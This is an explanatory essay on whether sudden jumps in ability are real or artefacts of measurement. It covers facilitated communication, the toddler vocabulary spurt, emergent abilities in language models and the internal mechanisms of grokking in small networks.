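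Researchers tested who was writing by controlling what the facilitator knew. *Authorship in facilitated communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) describes a 1993 experiment in which Wheeler and colleagues put up a screen so that the facilitator and the disabled person could see different pictures. The pair typed the correct name of the disabled person's picture only when the facilitator saw the same picture.

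Supporters objected that such experiments were unnatural and made people anxious, and that the method might still work for others. Saloviita and colleagues designed their study around these objections. They tested all 11 children who regularly used the method at the only two schools in a Finnish city that relied on it. The children had used it for one to three years, and staff considered six of them to have normal or superior intelligence based on the typed messages. The schools' own speech therapist ran the sessions in familiar rooms, without screens, and accepted approximate descriptions as well as exact words. The therapist asked facilitators to close their eyes when they were not supposed to see an object. In a reading task, the child and the facilitator saw the same words on only four of the 15 slips of paper.

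None of the 11 children passed. Two of them could write short words on their own, and both did worse with a facilitator's help. Saloviita and colleagues saw no sign of cheating. Facilitators seem to guide the child's hand with small movements without knowing it. Other research found that facilitators were surprised to learn that they had written the words themselves.

Saloviita and colleagues report that every study that controlled what the facilitator knew had found evidence against the method, while the uncontrolled studies supported it. Anxiety is a poor explanation for the negative results, because in the 1993 experiment the same pairs, in the same setting, could type the right word as long as the facilitator had seen the picture.

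In newer versions, the facilitator doesn't touch the person but holds up a letter board and prompts with words or gestures, which could still cue the speller. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026) reports on a review by Schlosser and colleagues, who found 5,856 publications that mention these methods and none that adequately tested who wrote the messages. Jaswal, a psychologist who defends the methods, replied that the review left out other kinds of evidence, such as eye-tracking data. Jaswal's own 2020 eye-tracking study concluded that the spellers were expressing their own thoughts. But looking at a letter before pointing to it shows only that eye and hand are coordinated, and a prompt from the facilitator could trigger both movements.

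A lack of adequate tests doesn't prove that every speller lacks language. Amaral, who edits a journal of autism research, thinks that some autistic people may benefit from spelling, especially those who learn to do it independently. When a person types without anyone holding the board or prompting them, there is little doubt about who wrote the words.

### What would prove hidden competence?

Parents did not notice some of the words their babies knew, and facilitators mistook their own language for that of the people they were helping. Close and affectionate observers can therefore underestimate or overestimate a person's language, so a claim that a silent child has hidden competence needs better support than the observers' conviction.

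The child needs a way to respond that avoids the suspected obstacle and that nobody else controls. A toddler's glance and the actions of Lenneberg's boy both qualify. Typing with a hand supported by a facilitator does not, because the facilitator can influence the answer.

**Anyone who could influence the answer must not know what it should be.** To ensure this, which is called blinding, the babies' parents wore visors and the Finnish facilitators closed their eyes. Blinding is necessary even when people are honest, as the facilitators were.

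**The test needs a control**, a comparison that rules out other explanations for the result. Bergelson and Swingley measured how much babies looked at the same picture when the parent named the other one, which ruled out the possibility that the babies simply liked that picture. A control is just as useful when a child fails. Wheeler and colleagues included trials in which both people saw the same picture, which showed that the pairs could type the answers under test conditions.

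The control also has to allow for lucky guesses. In Saul and colleagues' picture task, a child chose between two pictures for each of 12 words. A child who guessed every time would get six right on average, but about 2 percent of guessers would get at least ten. If all 193 children had guessed, about four of them would have seemed to understand most of the words.

Passing such a test shows only the ability it measured. A child who looks at the ball on hearing "ball" recognises a word but may not be able to follow a sentence. Byrnes's report that his son understood speech very well does not meet the standard for a different reason. The boy could respond without speaking, but his parents knew what they wanted him to do, and he could have relied on the glances, gestures and routines that accompany everyday requests. He may well have understood as much as Byrnes thought. Somebody could have checked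 by playing him recorded requests for one toy among several while his parents were out of sight.

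## When does the way of measuring create the jump?

A learner can seem to change suddenly because of how researchers measure performance. Psychologists debated this in the 2000s when studying toddlers' vocabularies, and AI researchers had much the same debate about language models nearly twenty years later. In both fields, some researchers reported a sharp change, and others replied that a steadily improving learner would have produced the same results.

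### The vocabulary spurt

Many psychologists believed that toddlers learn to say words in two stages, slowly until they know around 50 and then much faster. In a 2003 textbook, Laura Berk put the early pace at one to three words a month and the later pace at 10 to 20 a week. One explanation for this switch, known as the vocabulary spurt, was that the child suddenly realises that things have names. Others were that the child starts sorting objects into kinds, or becomes able to pick single words out of continuous speech.

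Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, objected that earlier studies had never properly tested for a switch. In most of them, researchers recorded a spurt once a child passed some rate of learning. Goldfield and Reznick, for example, required ten new words in two and a half weeks, and in 1990 they reported a spurt in 13 of 18 children. But every child must pass that rate eventually. A common estimate is that people know 60,000 words by age 18, which requires learning about nine a day, or some 160 every two and a half weeks. A child who sped up evenly from the first word would also reach the required rate, and researchers would record a spurt on that date. A trip to the zoo could also push a child past the threshold by supplying a dozen animal names at once.

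A real switch should look different. The child's rate of learning should be low, rise quickly, and then stay near a new, higher level. To look for this pattern, Ganger and Brent plotted the number of new words a child learned per day (*y*) against the number of words the child already knew (*x*), and fitted two curves to each child's data:

logistic: *y* = *a* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *c*)))

quadratic: *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*

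The logistic curve is S-shaped, where *a* is the final rate, *b* sets how steep the change is, and *c* is the vocabulary size at the middle of the change. For one child, *a* was 1.9 words a day, *b* was 0.25 and *c* was 45 words. The quadratic curve can bend upwards or downwards, but it has no point where a slow stage gives way to a fast one. Both curves have three adjustable numbers, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Ganger and Brent counted a spurt only if *c* fell between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic.

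The first test for a spurt covered 20 children, each from a different pair of twins, whose parents had kept a daily record of the words each twin used. Four children passed and a fifth was borderline. When only nouns were counted, one of 11 children had a clear spurt and another was borderline. A search up to 150 words, in case the spurt came late, found three clear cases among 18 children, none of them beyond 91 words.

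Twins may be unusual, since they get less individual attention and parents can confuse one twin's words with the other's. Ganger and Brent therefore read the numbers for 17 children in Goldfield and Reznick's study off the published graphs and ran the same test. Goldfield and Reznick had credited 13 of these children with a spurt, but one passed the test and one was borderline. The last child was Keren, whose mother had published a detailed record that seemed to show a spurt. The logistic curve explained 73.2 percent of the variation in her learning rate and the quadratic 72.4 percent, a difference too small to choose between them. Of the 38 children, five had a spurt, or seven with the borderline cases.

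These results weaken the old method more than they support gradual learning. Goldfield and Reznick's data had only one count every two and a half weeks, and both curves often fitted them almost perfectly, so a child who had switched could easily have failed to meet the 100-to-1 standard. For two of the twins, neither curve explained even 15 percent of the variation. The test found no clear sign of a switch in most children, but that doesn't prove they all learned gradually. The same uncertainty applies to Rescorla's 11 late talkers with fast-growing vocabularies, whose parents reported their words only about every two months.

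The dispute continues in child language research. *Parental Report via a Mobile App* (2022), a plan for a study of early vocabulary, used a definition of a spurt close to Ganger and Brent's and predicted that only a minority of children would clearly show one. But *Sociodemographic and Pre-Linguistic Factors in Early Vocabulary Acquisition* (2021) treats the exponential growth of children's vocabulary as evidence of a spurt, and suggests that children acquire a new way of learning at about 50 words. This inference is mistaken because in exponential growth the number of new words per day is proportional to the number already known, which gives a straight line with no switch on Ganger and Brent's graph.

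### Faster learning without a faster learner

If most children do not switch to a faster way of learning, their acceleration needs another explanation. *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion* (McMurray, 2007) offered one that requires no change in the child.

McMurray simulated a learner acquiring 10,000 words. Each word gained one point per time step, and the learner knew it once it had enough points. The number required followed a bell curve, so a few words were easy and far more were of middling difficulty. *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition* (2013) points out that a word's difficulty in real languages depends on many things, including how common it is, how long it is and how easily people can picture it. When many roughly independent influences add up, the total tends to follow a bell curve.

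According to the caption of McMurray's graph, the simulated learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. Its rate rose more than elevenfold, from about 0.6 words per step to 6.6, although it did exactly the same thing at step 3,000 as at step 1. Thousands of words of similar difficulty had been gaining points side by side since the start, and they reached their targets at about the same time. (The caption's numbers imply a bell curve centred near 3,100 steps, whereas the text puts the centre at 4,000. The argument works with either.)

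If *f*(*t*) is the number of words that need exactly *t* points, the learner acquires *f*(*t*) words at step *t*. The number of words learned in any period is the area under the difficulty curve over that period. Learning therefore speeds up as long as each level of difficulty contains more words than the one before, and slows down once the learner passes the peak of the curve.

McMurray then varied the assumptions. Learning still accelerated whether each known word made the remaining words easier or harder to learn. It also accelerated when the difficulties came from the real frequencies of 2,000 common English words. Learning accelerated as well in a version where all words needed the same number of points, but only one randomly chosen word gained a point at each step, with common words chosen more often.

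The basic simulated learner would not pass Ganger and Brent's test for a spurt. Its learning rate rises and then falls as its vocabulary grows, without the S-shaped change from one level to another that the test looks for.

The simulation produces the acceleration without special mechanisms, but children may have them anyway. Children probably don't gather evidence about words at a constant rate, since Frank and colleagues found that they recognise familiar words faster as they get older. The model also doesn't fully explain late talkers. If a late talker learned every word at half the usual speed, the curve would be twice as long, and its steepest part would come later and be half as steep. This could describe Rescorla's slower group, but it fits the faster group poorly, because those children's growth was at least as dramatic as that of ordinary toddlers.

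### Emergent abilities in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

Arithmetic was a prominent example. On a set of problems that included adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. In another test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later passed the test without the redesign GPT-3's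 developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues reported that on 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They did not claim that an ability always appears at a particular model size. They also warned that harmful abilities might emerge as models grew, just as useful ones had.

### A worked example of all-or-nothing scoring

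Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They start from the loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model's loss on one piece of an answer is ℓ, the probability it gives to the correct piece is *p* = e^(−ℓ), which also rises smoothly. But if the answer has *L* pieces and earns a point only when all of them are right, the chance of earning the point is about *p*^*L*.

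A task with 20 steps shows how much this matters:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As the chance *p* of getting each step right rises, the expected number of wrong steps falls in proportion, but the chance of completing the whole task barely changes at first and then rises sharply. For a task with 20 independent steps, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a third of a percentage point to the chance of completing it, while raising *p* from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15 points.

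Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 percent of the time should complete about one task in 87. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has roughly a 31 percent chance of completing none, and the testers might conclude that it can't do the task at all. A large gap in size between the tested models can also make a gradual rise look like a leap, much as yearly visits can make a late talker's progress look sudden. The two largest of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues had access to, for example, had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

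The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, a model that misreads a question may get every step wrong. They use the formula as an approximation that produces curves of the right general shape.

### Rescoring the same answers

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by how many digits someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct them, and performance improved smoothly instead. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the example of 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is nearly right and −9.34 is far off, but both score zero under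 all-or-nothing marking.

On a large enough set of test problems, even the smallest models got some answers completely right, more often than chance. The small models had a little of the ability all along, but the earlier tests had too few problems to detect it.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because they have only one step. The model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so its score may not change as long as another option has a higher probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this score with the Brier score for LaMDA, the apparent jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far all the model's probabilities are from the truth.

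More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scores, one for matching the right answer exactly and one for choosing the right option. This count is weaker evidence than the rescoring, since a widely used score will appear in more reports of any kind. But Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

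Pooling easy and hard questions can also create an apparent jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a combined score can appear to have a threshold even though performance on each group of questions changes more smoothly. McMurray's simulation has the same structure. Each word has its own threshold, and the vocabulary count rises sharply when many words cross theirs at about the same time.

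### A threshold that finer scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' losses were already improving while their test scores remained near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best a partial explanation, because it does not account for why the individual steps begin to improve, and because many of the jumps occurred on tasks that only require choosing among options.

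Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed up this second point. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss on the training text performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 11 percent.

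Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions using the probability the model gave to the right option. This score can show slight progress, but it also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold.

The Brier score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument would predict, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. A model that is certain of a wrong option gets the worst possible score, 2. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 by spreading its probability evenly, and Du's models did not beat 0.75 until they reached the threshold. More cautious guessing could also explain part of the early improvement in LaMDA's smooth Brier curves.

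The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the delay either, because one of the eight smoothly improving sets used similar multiple-choice questions about a passage the model could read. Du and colleagues suggest that the exam questions were harder because they required wider knowledge.

Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a delayed start to improvement, not a sudden leap to mastery. Still, someone watching only the flat part of the curve would have had no warning of the rise. Du and colleagues used the finer scores only on the exam questions, so the threshold for word problems could still come partly from requiring a completely correct answer. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into pieces, so testers can't use it as a warning line for other models.

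### Harm can depend on the whole task

For some dangerous tasks, only complete success matters, so an all-or-nothing score measures the danger and a steep rise in that score is real. If an intruder needs 20 successful steps to take control of a computer network, a model that reliably completes 18 of them may be of little use. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but in Quanta Magazine Wei replied that in arithmetic the right answer really is all that matters. The Stanford HAI article therefore went further than the evidence when it suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

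In the worked example, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing the whole task from 12 to 82 percent. The improvement on each step explains the jump, but the consequences for a defender could still change greatly from one model to the next.

A model with a low score can still be quite dangerous if failure has few consequences. With 80 percent reliability per step, a model has about a 1 percent chance of completing the 20-step task in one attempt, but a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same 80 percent chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 96 percent and its chance of completing the task in a single run rises to 44 percent. Dangerous tasks rarely fit such neat calculations, since some mistakes alert the defender and some steps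 are much harder than others. Still, the calculations show why testers need both scores. The whole-task score indicates what the model can do under the test conditions, and the step score indicates how close it is to doing more.

Schaeffer and colleagues also chose the smoother scores after the jumps were known. As the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta, their work doesn't explain how to predict which scores will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Using smoother scores to forecast an onset is a further problem.

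### Smooth curves can mislead too

When the same answers produce a jump under one score and a steady rise under another, the jump is not evidence that the learner changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported jumps in language models' abilities were products of the analysis, not that models never acquire abilities suddenly.

A smooth curve doesn't prove that learning was gradual, because it can be the sum of many small jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Michaud and others that networks learn language as many separate skills, each either present or absent. The average loss could then fall smoothly as the network learns more skills, while a task that requires a particular combination of them would improve suddenly once the network learned the last one.

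Comparisons between models of the same size provide some evidence that abilities can be all-or-nothing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models succeed more often, so average performance over many starts would rise smoothly with size, hiding the split between models that can do the task and models that cannot.

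*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain. The choice of score therefore explains some of the reported jumps but probably not all. To find out which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model, researchers need to follow individual networks through training and examine how their weights change.

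## What happens inside a network before it groks?

Researchers understand grokking, a network's delayed success on unseen examples, better than most sudden onsets of ability because the networks are small and each task follows a rule that a person can write down. They can therefore save copies of a network throughout training and look for traces of the rule while the test score is still flat.

### The original finding

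In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn only from the equations that 5 follows 4. The researchers trained it on half of the equations, about 4,650, and kept the rest for testing.

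The network got almost all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It had very little success on unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get almost all of them right. The long delay is more striking than the speed of the improvement. The improvement took up roughly nine tenths of the training, though it looks like a jump on a logarithmic time axis.

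The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task that involved combining rearrangements of five objects, the network could succeed with 25 to 30 percent of the table. In that range, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, training and test scores rose roughly together. The network failed on one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, within the training budget even when it had 95 percent of the table. A network whose test score stays flat after perfect training may therefore succeed later or not at all.

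### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a grokked network does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all its training sums right, but it reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the others only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

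The network turns each number into an angle:

angle of *a* = 360° × *k* × *a* / 113

Here *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by about 44.6 degrees, and adding 113 turns it through exactly 14 full circles. Numbers that differ by 113 therefore have the same angle, so the angles repeat when the numbers wrap around.

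Adding 70 and 60 at frequency 14 means adding their angles. With full turns removed, 70 is at 242.1 degrees and 60 is at 156.1 degrees. These add up to 398.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 38.2 degrees. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, so it is the answer.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines these values using trigonometric identities such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. This cosine is highest, at 1, when the two angles are equal.

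A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is only 3.2 degrees from the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, it is 172 degrees away and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

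### Three phases behind a flat test score

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities computed from the network's internals that change gradually as an ability forms.

**Restricted loss** is the network's loss calculated from only the parts of its output that belong to the five key frequencies. It falls as the rule becomes more useful on its own.

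**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples with those parts removed from the output. It is low when the network can rely on memorised answers, and rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
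| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular method. In the middle phase, the network kept getting its training sums right but relied less and less on memory. During cleanup, it lost most of what it had memorised, and its test performance improved abruptly. All-or-nothing marking does not explain the abruptness, because the loss on unseen sums also dropped suddenly.

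Both measures depend on hindsight, since Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) studied a signal that changes before grokking, the extent to which a network's units agree on one frequency or similar pattern. All 179 networks that eventually grokked had memorised their training examples first, and on average memorisation came longer before grokking than the signal did. A change before grokking is therefore weak evidence that a measure has detected the rule. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that the signal was a causal precursor of grokking.

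In the revised paper, Sivasankar also found that a researcher can miss a forming rule by looking for it in the wrong way. Multiplication turns into addition if one lists the numbers by their logarithms. Sivasankar read the same activity twice in 60 networks trained on multiplication, once with the answers in logarithmic order and once in ordinary order. In 59 of the networks, the logarithmic reading was the first to pass the threshold for agreement and stay above it for 500 steps. For two of the three moduli tested, it usually did so while the test score was still flat. In ordinary order, the signal nearly always appeared after grokking or not at all.

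### Why the rule wins late

Nanda's phases leave open why a network that already gets every training example right should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that training also rewards small weights. With weight decay, a steady pull on all the weights towards zero, training lowers this total:

loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

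Here λ sets how strongly training favors small weights. Larger weights make the network more confident in its right answers, which lowers the loss, but they also raise the second term. A circuit that achieves the same confidence with smaller weights is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other.

Memorising needs more weight with every added example, while a rule needs the same weight however many examples it covers. If each memorised answer needed one unit of weight and the rule needed 2,000, memorising would need less weight than the rule for 1,000 examples but more for 4,000. Varma and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

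A network succeeds late on unseen examples only if the general rule is also slower to learn than memorization. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made sets of answers, one right for all examples and the other only for the training examples. Success on unseen examples was delayed when the general set was slower to learn but needed smaller weights to produce the same output. It came at once when both sets were equally fast to learn, and never when the general set needed larger weights.

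The theory also predicted that a network could lose an ability it had grokked, a loss that Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They continued training networks that had grokked addition modulo 113 on a small part of the same data. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, because memorising the examples now needed smaller weights than computing the sums. As predicted, the critical number did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

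Near the critical number, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of them. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six improved late and only partially, with one stopping at 83 percent. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before mastering the task, so grokking is not always sudden.

The theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues had switched it off in their division run to show how late a network can start to succeed. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that training favors efficient circuits even without weight decay, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without it. They also don't explain why the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

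### Slow learning of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation for the slowness. A network's features are the quantities it computes from the input on the way to an answer. In what researchers call lazy training, the features hardly change, and the output changes almost in proportion to the weights:

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

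In this formula, *x* is the input, *w*₀ is the starting weights, *w* is the current weights, and ∇*f* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. The network is in effect recombining the features it started with. This can be enough to fit the training examples, but if those features suit the task poorly, the network does badly on new examples. In the later, "rich" phase, the features themselves change, and performance on unseen examples improves.

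Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with one setting, which multiplies the network's output. A high setting makes training lazier because a tiny change in the weights can change the answers. Raising it lengthened the delay, and lowering it eliminated grokking, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Grokking also required an intermediate amount of data. With too little, the network never succeeded on new examples, and with a great deal there was no delay.

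Varma and colleagues think that before the test score rises, the network must shift its strength from a memorising circuit to a more efficient one, and that weight decay drives this shift. Kumar and colleagues think the network must instead learn better features, which can happen without weight decay. They produced grokking on addition modulo 23 with no weight decay, while the overall size of the weights grew. This counts against the idea that grokking always requires the weights to shrink.

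The accounts can still be combined. Varma and colleagues assume that the general circuit is slow to learn, and lazy training is one possible reason. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy phase. But the two accounts imply different things about the flat period. A weak version of the rule may already be present if strength is moving between circuits, whereas the useful features have hardly begun to form if training is still purely lazy. Different cases may also have different causes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a delayed, abrupt improvement without any memorising solution, and suggests that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena.

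Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each example has one faint but perfectly reliable clue to the right answer, along with hundreds of random features that are unrelated to it. Some random features match the training answers by coincidence. The model quickly uses them to fit those answers, and only slowly learns to use the reliable clue. Its accuracy on new examples is

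Φ(θ / ‖*w*‖)

where θ is the strength of the reliable clue in the model's output, ‖*w*‖ is the size of the weights on the random features, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With 400 examples, 360 random features and no weight decay, ‖*w*‖ is about 3 × (1 − θ) after the quick phase. As θ rises toward 1, accuracy is only about 53 percent when θ is 0.2, which is close to chance, 63 percent when θ is 0.5 and 91 percent when θ is 0.8. The model can be halfway to the rule and still perform poorly because the random features outweigh the rule. The delay in this model does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents the model from ever reaching high accuracy.

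### Disturbing networks during the plateau

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, studied the flat period by perturbing networks and observing when they later grokked. They resumed training from a saved state with higher or lower weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the original weight decay and continued training. Across three tasks and 70 baseline runs, they tried ten changes of different strengths at each of 23,926 starting points, which gave 239,260 perturbed branches.

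In the main task, the network had to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 47 had the same parity (both even or both odd). In one example run, it had fitted its training examples by epoch 375 but did not reach 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs until about epoch 9,600. Disturbances before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when it grokked. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while the network was still at chance on unseen pairs, more weight decay made grokking happen earlier, less delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects.

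Lin and Wang also compared the weights of the disturbed and undisturbed runs when each reached 95 percent. After an early disturbance, networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights often performed much worse than those at either end, but after a late one they performed almost as well. Late disturbances therefore changed when the network succeeded but had little effect on which solution it found.

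Gradual shrinking of the weights doesn't explain the change. On the parity task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 percent of its earlier value throughout the flat period. Researchers have often seen weight size change alongside grokking, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link as still unclear.

The ordered responses show that training was moving toward the rule, but not that the network could already use it. To test for that, Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to the parity task. The right answers form a checkerboard on a grid of all pairs of numbers, so Lin and Wang kept only the part of the network's output that matched this pattern. In four runs, the resulting loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau of thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test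 loss. A search for the pattern in the network's last hidden layer also found almost nothing until around the time of grokking. Unlike Nanda's network, these networks apparently did not have a partly useful rule for thousands of epochs before their test scores rose.

Long plateaus of this kind were unusual on the parity task. Of 1,000 initial runs, 177 reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs, and only 105 of those also had a flat period of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a sharp rise. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of these. Selecting for long plateaus and sharp rises makes late signals more likely, so the results do not show how often a rule forms with so little notice. A different measure might also have found earlier progress, as the two number orders did in Sivasankar's work. The evidence for the ordered responses is stronger, because they also appeared in 16 modular addition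 runs that Lin and Wang had not selected for these features.

### Which model sizes grok?

Whether a network groks can depend on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest failed to learn the task within the training budget. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the training answers. Even larger ones memorised first and grokked later.

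Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising answers and learning the rule. They measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and to master division. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more. Consistent grokking, meaning a delay in all ten runs, began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes were in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988), although the predictions were typically about 48 percent too high. This fits Varma's claim that success is delayed only if the rule is slower to learn than the memorised answers.

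Raising the modulus also enlarges the table, and more data tends to remove the delay. Song and Ye predicted from their fitted curves that no network of any size would consistently grok with moduli above about 168. In the tests, consistent grokking persisted at 173, 181 and 191 but was absent at 193, 197 and 199, so the prediction was right about the general trend but only approximate about the boundary. The experiments on deeper networks were inconclusive.

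Larger networks can also be less likely to grok. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) describes a task with adjustable conflict between the roles its elements play. At one level of conflict, 7 of 12 networks with 12,000 weights grokked, compared with 2 of 12 with a million and none of 12 with 50 million. Networks with 50 million weights could grok when there was no conflict. Training time was limited, so the larger networks might have grokked with more training.

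These results come from small, artificial tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. However, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) report related delays on particular groups of examples or kinds of grammar.

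### Is this silent competence?

Nanda's network is the case that Millière and Rathkopf treat as a matter of access. Their view has some merit, because late in the flat period a researcher who knew the five frequencies could have filtered the network's output and obtained a lower loss on unseen sums.

But no tester could have brought out the ability by changing the test, because the network accepts only two numbers. There are no instructions to reword or worked examples to add. A researcher would have to alter the network's output or weights, and would need to know what to keep. The rule was also still developing, since restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. Before grokking, the network had a partial, growing mechanism rather than a finished ability, and memorised answers outweighed it. On the parity task, Lin and Wang found hardly even a partial mechanism.

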